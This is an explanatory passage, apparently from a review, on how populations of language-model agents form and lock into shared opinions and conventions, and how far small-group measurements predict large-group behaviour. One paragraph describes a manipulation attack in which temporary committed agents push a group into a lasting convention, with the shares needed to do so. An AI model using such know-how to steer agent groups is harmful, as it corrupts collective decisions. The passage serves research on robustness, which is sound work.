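If β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 69 percent of the time. But a large group that starts with a strong majority for the second opinion settles with about 94 percent holding it, and can stay that way for a very long time. With β = 2, a group can get trapped this way only if h is below about 0.27. For Google's Gemma 3, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen.

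A temporary attack can push a group into such a trap. In one experiment, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of 50 and later left, and the group kept the opinion they had promoted. In the word-matching game, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the word. A designer therefore cannot assume that groups running different models can withstand the same share of hostile agents. That share may also change with population size, which *WolfSociety* (2026) investigates for simulated financial markets.

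### Predicting large groups from small ones

These experiments also give some reason for optimism. Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of very large groups from a table of 1,365 memories, and the two numbers β and h were enough to predict which groups would get trapped. An engineer could measure a single agent's responses and calculate what a large group would do, without making a million model calls. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) seeks a general method for predicting, before a large run, which parts of a social mechanism will survive.

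But a single agent's responses may change with the size of the group. In the 2024 experiments, β fell as groups grew. In the 2026 experiments, which used mostly newer models, it stayed stable or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. An engineer who measured β at 20 agents could not have known which would happen. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) also found cases in which a model that predicted individual agents more accurately predicted the group less accurately.

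The experiments are also much simpler than most real work. Agents choose between a few fixed options, and those in a group usually run the same model. There is no table of 1,365 memories for an agent that writes software or negotiates a contract, and nobody has shown that two numbers describe its behaviour.

Testing at the planned deployment size avoids extrapolating from small groups, but the result holds only for that size and for the models and prompts tested. The test may still miss rare failures.
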